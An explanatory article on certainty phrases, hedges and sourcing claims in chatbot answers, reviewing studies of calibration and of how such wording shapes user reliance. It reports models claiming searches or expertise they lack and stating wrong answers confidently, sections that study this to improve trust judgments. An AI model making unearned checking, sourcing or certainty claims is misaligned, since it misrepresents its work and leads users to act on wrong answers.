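# Reliability-asserting phrases in AI model outputs and their effect on user trust

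## What reliability phrases claim and when a claim is earned

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often include reliability phrases in their answers. A reliability phrase is wording that presents the answer as reliable, such as "I'm certain", "studies show", "I checked this" or "as a doctor". People use the same phrases with each other, but a listener often knows the speaker or can ask to see the study. Someone reading a chatbot's answer may have only the text to judge by, so it matters how often the phrases are true and whether answers that contain them are more likely to be right.

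*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "What is the capital of Mauritania?" A model can give the correct answer, Nouakchott, plainly or with any of four kinds of reliability phrase.

| Kind of answer | Wording | Further claim | What would make the further claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | "It's Nouakchott." | None | Nothing; only the answer can be wrong |
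| Certainty phrase | "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." | The model has the highest confidence | Its confidence is lower, or answers with this wording are often wrong |
| Sourcing phrase | "According to Encyclopaedia Britannica, it's Nouakchott." | Britannica gives Nouakchott as the capital | Britannica contains no such statement |
| Checking claim | "I looked this up, and it's Nouakchott." | The model ran a search that returned Nouakchott | No search took place, or it returned something else |
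| Expertise claim | "As a geographer, I can tell you it's Nouakchott." | The answer comes from a geographer | No geographer had any part in it |

All five answers are right about Mauritania, but the further claim can still be false. For example, a model without web access can write "I looked this up" and name the correct city.

A certainty phrase expresses a degree of confidence, and no outside record establishes how confident a model is. Sourcing phrases, checking claims and expertise claims state facts that somebody with the right access can verify. A reader can look up whether Britannica's entry on Mauritania names Nouakchott, and someone with the log of the model's tool calls (the requests it sent to a search engine or another program) can see whether it ran a search. A model's claim to be a geographer is false, since a language model holds no degree or licence.

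Some expertise claims, such as "in my clinical experience", only imply a profession. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the broader concept of "expert mimicry", in which citations, orderly structure and an assertive tone make a model's answer resemble an expert's. Tone alone is not an expertise claim, because it gives readers no qualification to look for.

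### Hedges, boosters and evidentials

Linguists were studying most of these phrases long before chatbots produced them. In *Hedges*, Lakoff (1973) gave the name "hedges" to "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Lakoff was writing about membership in categories. "A chicken is sort of a bird" is true or nearly so, while "a robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin is fully a bird. Lakoff's original list also included "very" and "strictly speaking", which sharpen a claim.

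Later writers gave the sharpening words and the blurring words separate names. Hyland (2008), *Persuasion, Interaction and the Construction of Knowledge*, a study of 240 research papers, defines hedges as devices that withhold full commitment to a claim, and boosters, such as "definitely" and "sure", as devices that express certainty. Computer scientists often call hedges "weakeners" and certainty phrases "strengtheners", and use "epistemic marker" for both. A plain statement is an answer with no epistemic marker.

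Even between people, these words do more than report confidence. Writers hedge to be accurate, to protect themselves in case they turn out wrong, and to show readers respect (Hyland, 2005, *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*). Speakers strengthen a statement when they want to persuade (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*). Plain statements aren't neutral either. Hyland found hedges almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks from the same three disciplines, because textbooks mostly present claims as accepted fact. A reader used to textbooks has reason to take an unhedged sentence as settled knowledge, and a chatbot's plain answers look much like a textbook's.

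Sourcing phrases and checking claims belong with a different group of words, the evidentials, which mark where the speaker's knowledge comes from. These are optional in English, but the grammar of some languages requires them. In Aikhenvald's example, a speaker of Tariana, a North Arawak language, who says that the dog bit the man must add a suffix showing whether the speaker saw it, heard it, assumed it or was told it by someone else. *Evidentials* (Aikhenvald, 2015) lists six meanings that recur in such systems. Two of them, "reported" and "quotative", mark second-hand information, but only the quotative names the source. "According to Britannica" resembles the quotative. A checking claim is nearer to the forms for first-hand evidence, since it implies that the model has seen the result.

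In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) applied these distinctions to language models and sorted fifty phrases by type. In their scheme, an evidential can strengthen or weaken a claim, so "I heard it's Nouakchott" may leave a reader less sure than the bare answer would. They also count factive verbs, such as "know" and "realize", as strengtheners. "We know it's Nouakchott" presupposes that the answer is true, though it contains no word for confidence. They separate phrases that cite a source ("Wikipedia says") from phrases that leave it unspecified ("They said"). "Studies show" falls between the two because it sounds like a citation but names no study that a reader could find.

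### Earned and unearned phrases

A reliability phrase is earned when the source, check or qualification it reports exists and supports the answer. Suppose a model writes "I tested this code" after running one test, on an input that never reaches the faulty line. The phrase is unearned because the test, though real, does not support the claim that the code works.

Certainty phrases need a different standard because they can't be checked against a document or log. A certainty phrase is unearned when it expresses more certainty than the accuracy of the answers containing it supports. If a model writes "I'm certain" on 1,000 answers and 700 of them are right, the phrase is unearned. This standard applies to a pattern of use, so one wrong answer marked "I'm certain" proves little, whereas a single "I looked this up" is false if the model did no search.

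A sourcing phrase can be earned even when the answer is wrong, as when a model faithfully quotes an out-of-date encyclopedia and repeats its error. An answer can also be right when the phrase is unearned, as in the Nouakchott example, where the model claimed a search it never ran.

Users also cannot always tell which phrases are earned, because an honest sourcing phrase without a link looks the same as an invented one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives the example "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." The wording suggests that evidence exists, while a link to the notice would let the user inspect it, though the linked page may not support the claim. The study examined 368,644 exchanges from public collections of chatbot conversations, in which a user had replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Language that invoked research,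 reports, experts or some other outside authority appeared in 31.9% of the model's answers, and a written web address in 1.33%. The gap is wide, even though part of it may lie in the records, since the collections differ in which source links they preserve and the word lists used to detect the language were broad.

### When a phrase is informative

A reliability phrase is useful to a user if answers with it are more likely to be right than answers without it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and the phrase appears in 30 of the right ones. Answers with the phrase are then more likely to be right only if it appears in fewer than 20 of the wrong ones.

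| Wrong answers with the phrase | Accuracy with the phrase | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 | 30 of 34, or 88% | 30 of 66, or 45% |
| 16 of 40 | 30 of 46, or 65% | 30 of 54, or 56% |
| 20 of 40 | 30 of 50, or 60% | 30 of 50, or 60% |

If the phrase appears on 4 wrong answers, it is a good guide. If it appears on 16, it barely helps, because a user who knew only the model's overall record would already expect 60% of answers to be right, and the phrase raises that to 65%. If it appears on 20, it is on half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so it gives the user no information about whether an answer is right.

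The same result follows from Bayes' rule. Before the user reads the phrase, the odds that an answer is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The phrase multiplies those odds by its rate among right answers divided by its rate among wrong ones. If 16 wrong answers contain the phrase, the multiplier is 50% over 40%, or 1.25, which raises the odds to 1.875 and the probability to 65%. If only 4 do, the multiplier is 50% over 10%, or 5, which raises the odds to 7.5 and the probability to 88%. If the rates are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change. The calculation doesn't include how emphatic the phrase is, so even "I'm absolutely, completely certain" helps a user only if the model uses it at a lower rate in wrong answers than in right ones.

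A phrase can be earned without being informative. If a model attached a genuine citation to all 100 answers, and each source contained what the model took from it, answers with citations would still be right 60% of the time. "I'm certain" is informative but unearned. Answers with that phrase are right 88% of the time, so it separates good answers from bad ones quite well, but about one in eight is wrong, which is a lot for a claim of certainty.

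### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. In an example from Ulmer and colleagues, if a model gives its confidence as 0.45, then 45 out of 100 such answers should be correct. Words are harder to score than numbers because they have no agreed values. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

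*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) avoids the vagueness by defining a marker's confidence as the observed accuracy of the responses that contain it. If a model's "I'm certain" answers are right 65% of the time, "I'm certain" means 65% confidence. Researchers can use this definition, but users cannot apply it without the model's accuracy record, and they will read "certain" as they would from a person. The two readings can differ widely. Across nine models from 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that only 53% of the answers with certainty phrases were right.

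A phrase can be well calibrated without being informative. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, a model that marked every answer "60% sure" would be perfectly calibrated, but users couldn't tell which 60 to act on. Proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best expected score when they state their true confidence, reward both calibration and the ability to distinguish answers that are likely to be correct from those that aren't.

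Faithful calibration measures whether a model's words match its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is true. Researchers can estimate internal confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, or by asking the same question many times and seeing how often the answer changes. If a model names Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania on every attempt, its "I'm confident" is faithful even though the answer is wrong (the capital is Dodoma). A reader deciding whether to act on an answer therefore needs calibration in the ordinary sense, since faithful calibration is more relevant to whether the model has misreported its own state.

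### Trust, reliance and overreliance

These phrases affect both users' trust and their reliance, and the two can diverge. Trust is an attitude, which *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is an act, such as copying the answer into a report, taking the dose, or running the code. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since a patient who trusts a chatbot may still check the dose. People also rely on answers to save time, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, so a hurried student may copy an answer they half doubt.

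Researchers therefore measure trust mostly with questionnaires and reliance by observing choices. Conversation records capture only some of these choices. Biswas and Lin classify each user's next message as accepting, checking or challenging the answer, so a user who confirmed the answer on another website without saying so would probably count as accepting it.

Overreliance is acting on an answer that is wrong. A programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole has overrelied, whatever they felt about the model. Underreliance is rejecting an answer that is right, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that it can do as much harm. Suppose a user acts on each of the 100 answers that carries the phrase and rejects the rest. The user overrelies 4 times if 4 wrong answers carry the phrase and 16 times if 16 do. In both cases, the user also underrelies 30 times, because 30 right answers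 lack the phrase.

For this reason, making users trust a model more is a poor aim in itself. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) recounts that researchers have argued instead for appropriate reliance, which means relying on the model when it is right and holding back when it is wrong. This is easy to score on trivia questions with known answers, but much harder on health questions, where the right course often depends on the person asking.

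### Preference training and reward models

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which includes all kinds of reliability phrases used by people who may well have earned them. Developers then train the model further on what people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to score answers, giving higher scores to those people would probably choose. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs of answers.

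A reward model usually receives only the request and the text of the answer, and "I looked this up" reads the same whether or not the assistant ran a search. The score therefore doesn't reflect whether the phrase was earned, unless the people comparing answers check for the search or the developers also give the reward model the log of tool calls.

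## Whether certainty phrases track accuracy

Between June and November 2023, Zhou and colleagues asked nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2, 284 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects and gives four options per question. Each model answered each question under 49 different prompts, for a total of 125,244 answers. One prompt contained only the question. The others also told the model to reason step by step, to state how certain it was, or to do both.

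The models rarely indicated their confidence unless prompted to. Epistemic markers appeared in about 5% of answers when the prompt was the question alone, 16% when the answer included step-by-step reasoning, and 65% when the prompt asked for markers. Across the 48 longer prompts, 20% of answers contained a certainty phrase and 14% contained a hedge.

As mentioned earlier, answers with certainty phrases were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with hedges and 25% for guessing. Accuracy was therefore higher when the wording was more certain, but certainty phrases also appeared in 17% of all wrong answers. Together, these figures imply that roughly 45% of all answers were right, and that about 24% of the right ones contained a certainty phrase. By the odds calculation in the previous section, a certainty phrase had a multiplier of about 1.4, which raises the chance of a right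 answer only from 45% to 53%.

### Accuracy, marker by marker

Zhou and colleagues' totals combine all certainty phrases, so a few reliable phrases could be hidden among many unreliable ones. A model might also use a phrase in an odd but consistent way, such as writing "fairly certain" on answers that, in every subject, are right 70% of the time.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* looks for this kind of consistency. It calculates the accuracy score described earlier separately for each marker W, model M and dataset D:

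Conf(W, D, M) = (right answers containing W) ÷ (all answers containing W)

The researchers calculated the scores on one set of questions and then checked how well they predicted accuracy on new ones. They measured the mismatch as expected calibration error (ECE). This standard measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

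ECE = sum over all groups of (group's share of answers) × |group's accuracy − group's confidence|

Suppose that on the first set of questions, 80% of answers containing "fairly certain" were right, as were 50% of those containing "possibly". Of 100 new answers, 60 contain "fairly certain" and 75% of those are right, while 40 contain "possibly" and 65% of those are right. The gaps are 5 and 15 points. Weighting each gap by the phrase's share of the new answers gives an error of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15, or 9 points.

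The study covered seven models, including GPT-4o and several smaller open ones, and seven datasets, ranging from school mathematics to medicine and law. The error averaged 8% when the new questions came from the same dataset as the first set, and 18% when they came from a different one. When the models stated a percentage instead of using words, the error was 17%. Words interpreted using the model's own record were therefore more accurate than percentages within a dataset, but they lost that advantage when the dataset changed.

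Even the order of the markers changed between datasets. The researchers ranked each model's markers by accuracy on every dataset and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average was 0.21, and the most consistent model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached only 0.37. If a model's "probably" answers are more accurate than its "possibly" answers on medical questions, that is weak evidence that the same will be true on legal ones. More accurate models tended to have more consistent rankings (a correlation of 0.75), though the comparison covered only seven models.

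A marker's score correlated strongly with the model's overall performance on the dataset (0.76 on average). "Fairly certain" therefore gives some information about the answer it accompanies, but its accuracy also varies with the difficulty of the questions, which a user usually can't see. The scores also covered a narrow range. Markers used at least ten times fell below 10% accuracy in only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset, so the models had almost no wording that reliably meant "this is probably wrong".

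### Internal confidence, marker by marker

A marker that tracks accuracy poorly could still track the model's internal confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with a score that they call marker internal confidence (MIC). For a marker E, it is the average internal confidence of the sentences that contain E:

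MIC(E, M, D) = (sum of internal confidence over sentences containing E) ÷ (number of sentences containing E)

To estimate a sentence's internal confidence, the researchers sampled 20 more answers to the same question. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each one was consistent with the sentence. An inconsistent answer counted as 1, an unclear one as 0.5 and a consistent one as 0, and internal confidence was 1 minus the average. If 3 of the 20 answers contradict the sentence and 2 are unclear, its internal confidence is 1 − 4/20, or 0.80. The method measures only how repeatable an answer is.

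Researchers usually measure faithful calibration by comparing this internal confidence with how decisive the wording sounds to people. A judge model rates each sentence's decisiveness from 0 to 1. In Liu and Cohan's check of those ratings, sentences with "likely" averaged 0.71, while people typically put the word at 0.70. The faithfulness of an answer is then:

F = 1 − average over its sentences of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

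For example, GPT-5 answered one question with "It was likely Brent", although its internal confidence was 1.00. The answer's decisiveness was about 0.71. Its faithfulness was also about 0.71, because the wording was more cautious than the model's behaviour warranted.

The usual score for a whole dataset, cMFG, averages F within ten bands of internal confidence and gives each band equal weight. A simple average of F would overrate a model that is nearly always confident and never hedges. Under cMFG, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5, as does one whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. A perfect match between wording and confidence scores 1.

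Unlike this score, MIC doesn't depend on how people read the words, so it can detect a model that uses "perhaps" strangely but always at the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan calculated MIC for 13 models on 11 datasets, prompting the models to hedge their answers with at most one marker per sentence. Again, the scores carried over well to new questions from the same dataset, with average errors between 0.08 and 0.16, and less well to other datasets, with errors between 0.12 and 0.29.

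For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the score for the same certainty phrase can vary widely between datasets. PopQA contains questions about films, books and people, SimpleQA contains short, hard factual questions, HaluEval tests whether a model can detect invented claims in a text, and SciQ contains science exam questions.

| Marker | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
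| "probably" | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

"Possibly" on a science question accompanied higher internal confidence than "probably" on a question about a film. On SimpleQA, internal confidence was slightly higher for "might" than for "probably", but gaps that small mean little because confidence varied much more among sentences with the same marker. In one answer, the model wrote that it was "uncertain" whether the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, yet its internal confidence in the sentence was 1.00, compared with an average of 0.35 for "uncertain" on that dataset.

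### Why the two studies differ on ranking

Liu and Cohan also compared the order of the markers across datasets. The median model had a rank correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.21 in the earlier paper. The median was 0.77 when they also counted the plain statement as a marker.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank correlation with plain statements | Rank correlation without them |
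|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

One item can have this much influence because the lists are short. Suppose a model uses four hedges, which rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one dataset and 2, 4, 1, 3 on another. The rank correlation is exactly 0. If the plain statement ranks first on both datasets, adding it raises the correlation to 0.5, although the order of the hedges has not changed. The high correlations mostly reflect the difference between hedging and not hedging, and most models did not rank their hedges consistently across datasets. Removing the plain statement lowered the correlation for 11 of the 13 models. The exceptions were Qwen3-1.7B, whose correlation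 barely changed, and Llama 3.3 70B, whose correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.80.

The two papers also differ in that the 2025 scores measure how often answers with a marker are right, while MIC measures how repeatable those answers are, and a model can repeat a mistake. Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies, which allows a closer comparison, although the datasets differ. Its rank correlation was 0.11 by accuracy, compared with 0.46 by internal confidence when plain statements were included and 0.18 when they were excluded. Most of the apparent disagreement for this model therefore comes from how the researchers treated plain statements rather than from the choice between accuracy and internal confidence.

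The Gemini 3 models have some of the lowest errors across datasets, but this doesn't clearly show good wording, because their markers barely differed from each other. Within a dataset, the typical spread between markers was only about 8% of their average score, compared with 16% for GPT-5 and 28% for GPT-5 Mini. Markers that all go with nearly the same confidence are easy to predict but give users little information. GPT-5's markers were more distinct, but they carried over poorly between datasets and didn't always follow the expected order. On SciQ, its plain statements averaged 0.74, below the 0.81 for answers with "most likely".

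### Answers that nobody asked to be hedged

Liu and Cohan asked for hedges in their prompt, whereas most users just ask a question. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, but it hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

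For *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues ran a more controlled test in May 2026 on five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They told the models to answer accurately and concisely and didn't mention confidence. Two raters then classified the wording as hedged (such as "I think" or "might"), assertive (such as "definitely"), or in between (plain statements and words such as "likely").

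| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a hedge | 11.1% | 24.7% |
| Share without a hedge | 88.9% | 75.3% |

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a hedge was a useful warning. The absence of a hedge was weak reassurance, because the error rate for all attempted answers was only slightly higher, at about 44%. Sadi and colleagues measure how well wording separates wrong answers from right ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded more doubtfully than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. The models' wording scored 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

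Only 2.1% of the wrong answers were assertive, so the typical confident error in this test was a plain statement, and "I'm certain" was too rare to matter much. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found certainty phrases in 17% of wrong answers, but most of their prompts had asked for expressions of certainty, so the difference doesn't show that newer models use such phrases less often.

The models also often failed to hedge when they could hardly have known the answer. Sadi and colleagues wrote a second version of each of their 142 questions with the key detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. They hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers and 22.3%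 of the wrong answers to the full questions, a difference that could be chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to the incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption about it.

The exact percentages depend on what the raters counted as a hedge, since treating "likely" as a plain statement increases the share of errors without a hedge. The raters agreed only moderately on wording at first, but reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again.

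Models also vary widely in how often they hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the share of errors without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of what models should do when a document contradicts what they have learned, found no hedge word in 67% of a Qwen model's answers and 29% of a Llama model's. If a model seldom hedges, a missing hedge is weaker evidence that it is confident.

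### Reasoning models

Reasoning models might express their confidence more accurately because they write out a long chain of thought before answering and can notice problems as they do. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with ordinary versions of the same models on six datasets. Each model rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The reasoning model was better on every measure of calibration in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

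On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-32B had a calibration error of 0.129, and a reasoning model built on it had an error of 0.042. The two were about equally accurate, so greater knowledge alone doesn't explain the better calibration. Qwen2.5-32B put more than 80% of its answers on two steps of the confidence scale, around 85% and 95%. The reasoning model used more of the scale, and its stated confidence became more accurate as its chain of thought went on. Its calibration worsened when the researchers removed the parts where it tried alternatives or went back over its work. On a harder set of factual questions, the reasoning model's error was still 0.195, compared with 0.297 for Qwen2.5-32B.

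Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found a less favourable result when they studied the wording inside the chain of thought. They compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long examples of reasoning. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote more hesitations and corrections, and the decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.96 to 0.58 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Its internal confidence, estimated from hidden states and token probabilities, barely changed (0.91 to 0.93), and the match between wording and internal confidence fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

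Gani and colleagues estimated models' internal confidence in three ways, and the estimates differed for the same text. Over whole chains of thought, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with an estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with one from resampling. Any claim that a model's words are faithful to its internal confidence therefore depends on which estimate the researcher used.

An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 63% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Its reasoning scored 0.83 for decisiveness on the first and 0.68 on the second. The wording was more cautious on the second, but by far less than the fall in accuracy would justify.

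The two results are compatible. Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence rating at the end and compared it with whether the answer was right, while Gani and colleagues scored unrequested wording along the way and compared it with internal confidence. Reasoning seems to help a model rate its answer when asked. Neither study tested the phrases a reasoning model puts in its final answer unprompted, which is the part most users read. Sadi and colleagues set reasoning to its lowest level or turned it off, as did Liu and Cohan, so their results don't settle that question either.

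### Other settings and languages

How well certainty phrases and hedges track accuracy also depends on the role a model is asked to play. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. They scored the phrases with Yule's Y, which is 1 if certainty phrases appear only on right answers and hedges only on wrong ones, and −1 if the pattern is reversed. Across the roles and a second test on different school subjects, the scores covered nearly the whole range. In roles with a strict hierarchy, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, most of the models expressed uncertainty in almost every answer, so their hedges did little to show which answers were doubtful.

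How well certainty phrases track accuracy also varies by language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found confidently worded errors in all five languages it tested, and more hedges in Japanese than in English. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 small and medium-sized open models in seven languages. They assigned each phrase the range of confidence that native speakers read into it, so they tested calibration as users would understand the words. Calibration was best in English, significantly better than in every other language except French.

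On multiple-choice questions, certainty phrases were better calibrated than stated percentages, but worse than the probabilities the models assigned to the options. When the models had to write their own answers, the phrases had a calibration error of 0.49, so a reader who took them at face value would have misjudged the chance of a right answer by about 49 percentage points on average. The error was partly due to the models' size, since larger models were better calibrated.

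### Using markers within and across subjects

Suppose a model's "fairly confident" answers are right 90% of the time in chemistry and its hedged answers 80%, while on film trivia the figures are 60% and 40%. The phrase indicates higher accuracy in both subjects, but a student who has learned from chemistry questions that "fairly confident" means 90% will rely on the model too much when asking about films. A student who compares only the wording would also choose to check a hedged chemistry answer over a confident film answer, even though the chemistry answer is more likely to be right. Qwen3-32B's scores show this pattern, with "possibly" on science questions scoring higher than "probably" on PopQA.

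Markers are therefore more useful for choosing between answers on the same subject than for deciding whether to trust an answer on a new subject. A student with ten chemistry answers and time to check three should start with the hedged ones. A developer could measure how often answers with each marker are correct in each subject, then show users that figure instead of the marker. But users' questions aren't sorted by subject, and *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* found larger errors in such estimates on mixed datasets such as MMLU, even when the new questions came from the same mixture.

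Checking only hedged answers also misses most errors. In Sadi and colleagues' data, a user doing this would have checked about 17% of the answers and found about 25% of the errors. Checking the same number of answers at random would have found about 17% of the errors.

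## How certainty phrases and hedges change reliance

People who take advice often can't judge what the adviser knows, so they go by how sure the adviser sounds. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, and Price and Stone studied it in 2004 in people's judgments of forecasters. It works well if advisers are surer of the things they know and face consequences for being confidently wrong, but badly if an adviser sounds equally sure about everything.

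The heuristic may not extend to chatbots. In HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, the researcher Clara Colombatto notes that people usually convey how confident they are in their advice, but AI answers lack those cues. Their absence doesn't seem to make users wary. In a study from the University of Waterloo and University College London, described in Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans* (2026), people found AI answers more credible than human answers with identical content. Certainty phrases and hedges supply some of the missing cues, and several experiments have measured how much people act on them.

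### A trivia game with an AI agent

Zhou and colleagues built a game in which players faced trivia questions about capital cities with the help of an AI agent called Marvin. A player might see the question "What is the capital of Palau?" and the start of Marvin's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". The player then chose to rely on Marvin or to look up the answer later. The researchers picked the hardest questions on the quiz site Sporcle so that players would have to base this choice on Marvin's wording.

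In the first version, 25 players in the United States each judged 106 openings, most of them phrases that real models had often produced. The players never saw the rest of the answer. They relied on Marvin 89% of the time after a certainty phrase, 86% after a plain statement and 10% after a hedge.

In the game, adding a certainty phrase to an answer raised reliance by only 3 percentage points, while adding a hedge removed most of the reliance. Players therefore treated "The answer is" almost exactly like "I'm certain it's". This matters because models seldom use epistemic markers unless a prompt asks for them, and people can act on a wrong answer even when it has no certainty phrase. The effect of certainty phrases may be small partly because players already relied on plain statements so much that there was little room for an increase. Users who start out more doubtful might respond more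 to "I'm certain".

Reliance also varied a great deal between individual phrases.

| Start of Marvin's answer | Players who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I know it's" | 100% |
| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
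| "It is possible it's" | 20% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

With 25 players, each person accounts for 4 percentage points, so small differences mean little. "It's very likely it's" scored 56%, below "It is likely it's", but the difference was only three players. The gap between "likely" and "probable" is harder to dismiss, although the words mean nearly the same thing. Players were divided on phrases in the middle of the table, so if a developer has a model write "I think it's", some users will probably act on the answer and others will look it up.

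### Five misleading answers

The other three versions of the game tested what happens when the wording is sometimes misleading. Each had 25 new players and 50 rounds. Players now saw Marvin's whole answer, and after each decision they saw the outcome and their updated score.

| Player's choice | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on Marvin | +1 | −1 |
| Look it up | 0 | 0 |

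Half of Marvin's answers were wrong and named the country's largest city other than the capital. A player who always relied on Marvin would therefore score zero, as would one who always looked things up. Players could only score above zero by using the wording of Marvin's answers. Their pay didn't depend on the score, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% to filter out people who weren't trying.

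In the calibrated version, certainty phrases came only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones. Players relied on 94% of answers with certainty phrases in the early rounds and 99% after about 20 rounds, while their reliance on hedged answers fell from 7% to about 1%. Overall, they made the right choice 97% of the time.

The overconfident version was the same except that five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds carried certainty phrases. Only 66% of the answers with certainty phrases in those rounds were right, but players relied on 81% of them, including 73% of the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but it was a sensible way to play. If an answer has probability p of being right, relying on it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive whenever p is above one half. At 66%, a player who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones did best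 by relying on all of them.

The same behaviour would be a mistake where errors carry a larger penalty. If a wrong answer loses c points and a right one still earns 1, relying on the answer gains points on average only when p, the probability that it is right, exceeds c ÷ (1 + c). For c = 4, the threshold is 80%. A user who treats a certainty phrase about a drug dose the way these players treated one about a capital city could cause serious harm.

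The effects outlasted the misleading answers. In the later rounds, when certainty phrases again came only with right answers, players in the overconfident version made the right choice 86% of the time. In the underconfident version, where five right answers in the first 20 rounds carried hedges, players made the right choice less often at first (66%, compared with 76% in the overconfident version) but recovered to 98%. Over 30 rounds, those later rates amount to about four bad decisions after overconfidence and fewer than one after underconfidence. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because players lost a point when they relied on a confident error but only missed gaining one when they looked up a hedged answer that was right.

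Misused certainty phrases also made players more likely to rely on hedged answers. Players in the overconfident version relied on 9% of hedged answers, against a comparison rate of 3%, even though every hedged answer they saw was wrong. The game ended after 50 rounds, so it can't show how long either effect would have lasted.

### Hedges in answers to medical questions

Players in the game could look something up without effort, and the questions gave them little else to go on. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) set a more natural task in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links, from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had generated the answers, and four of the eight were wrong.

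One group saw the answers without hedges. For the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

| Group | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
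|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |

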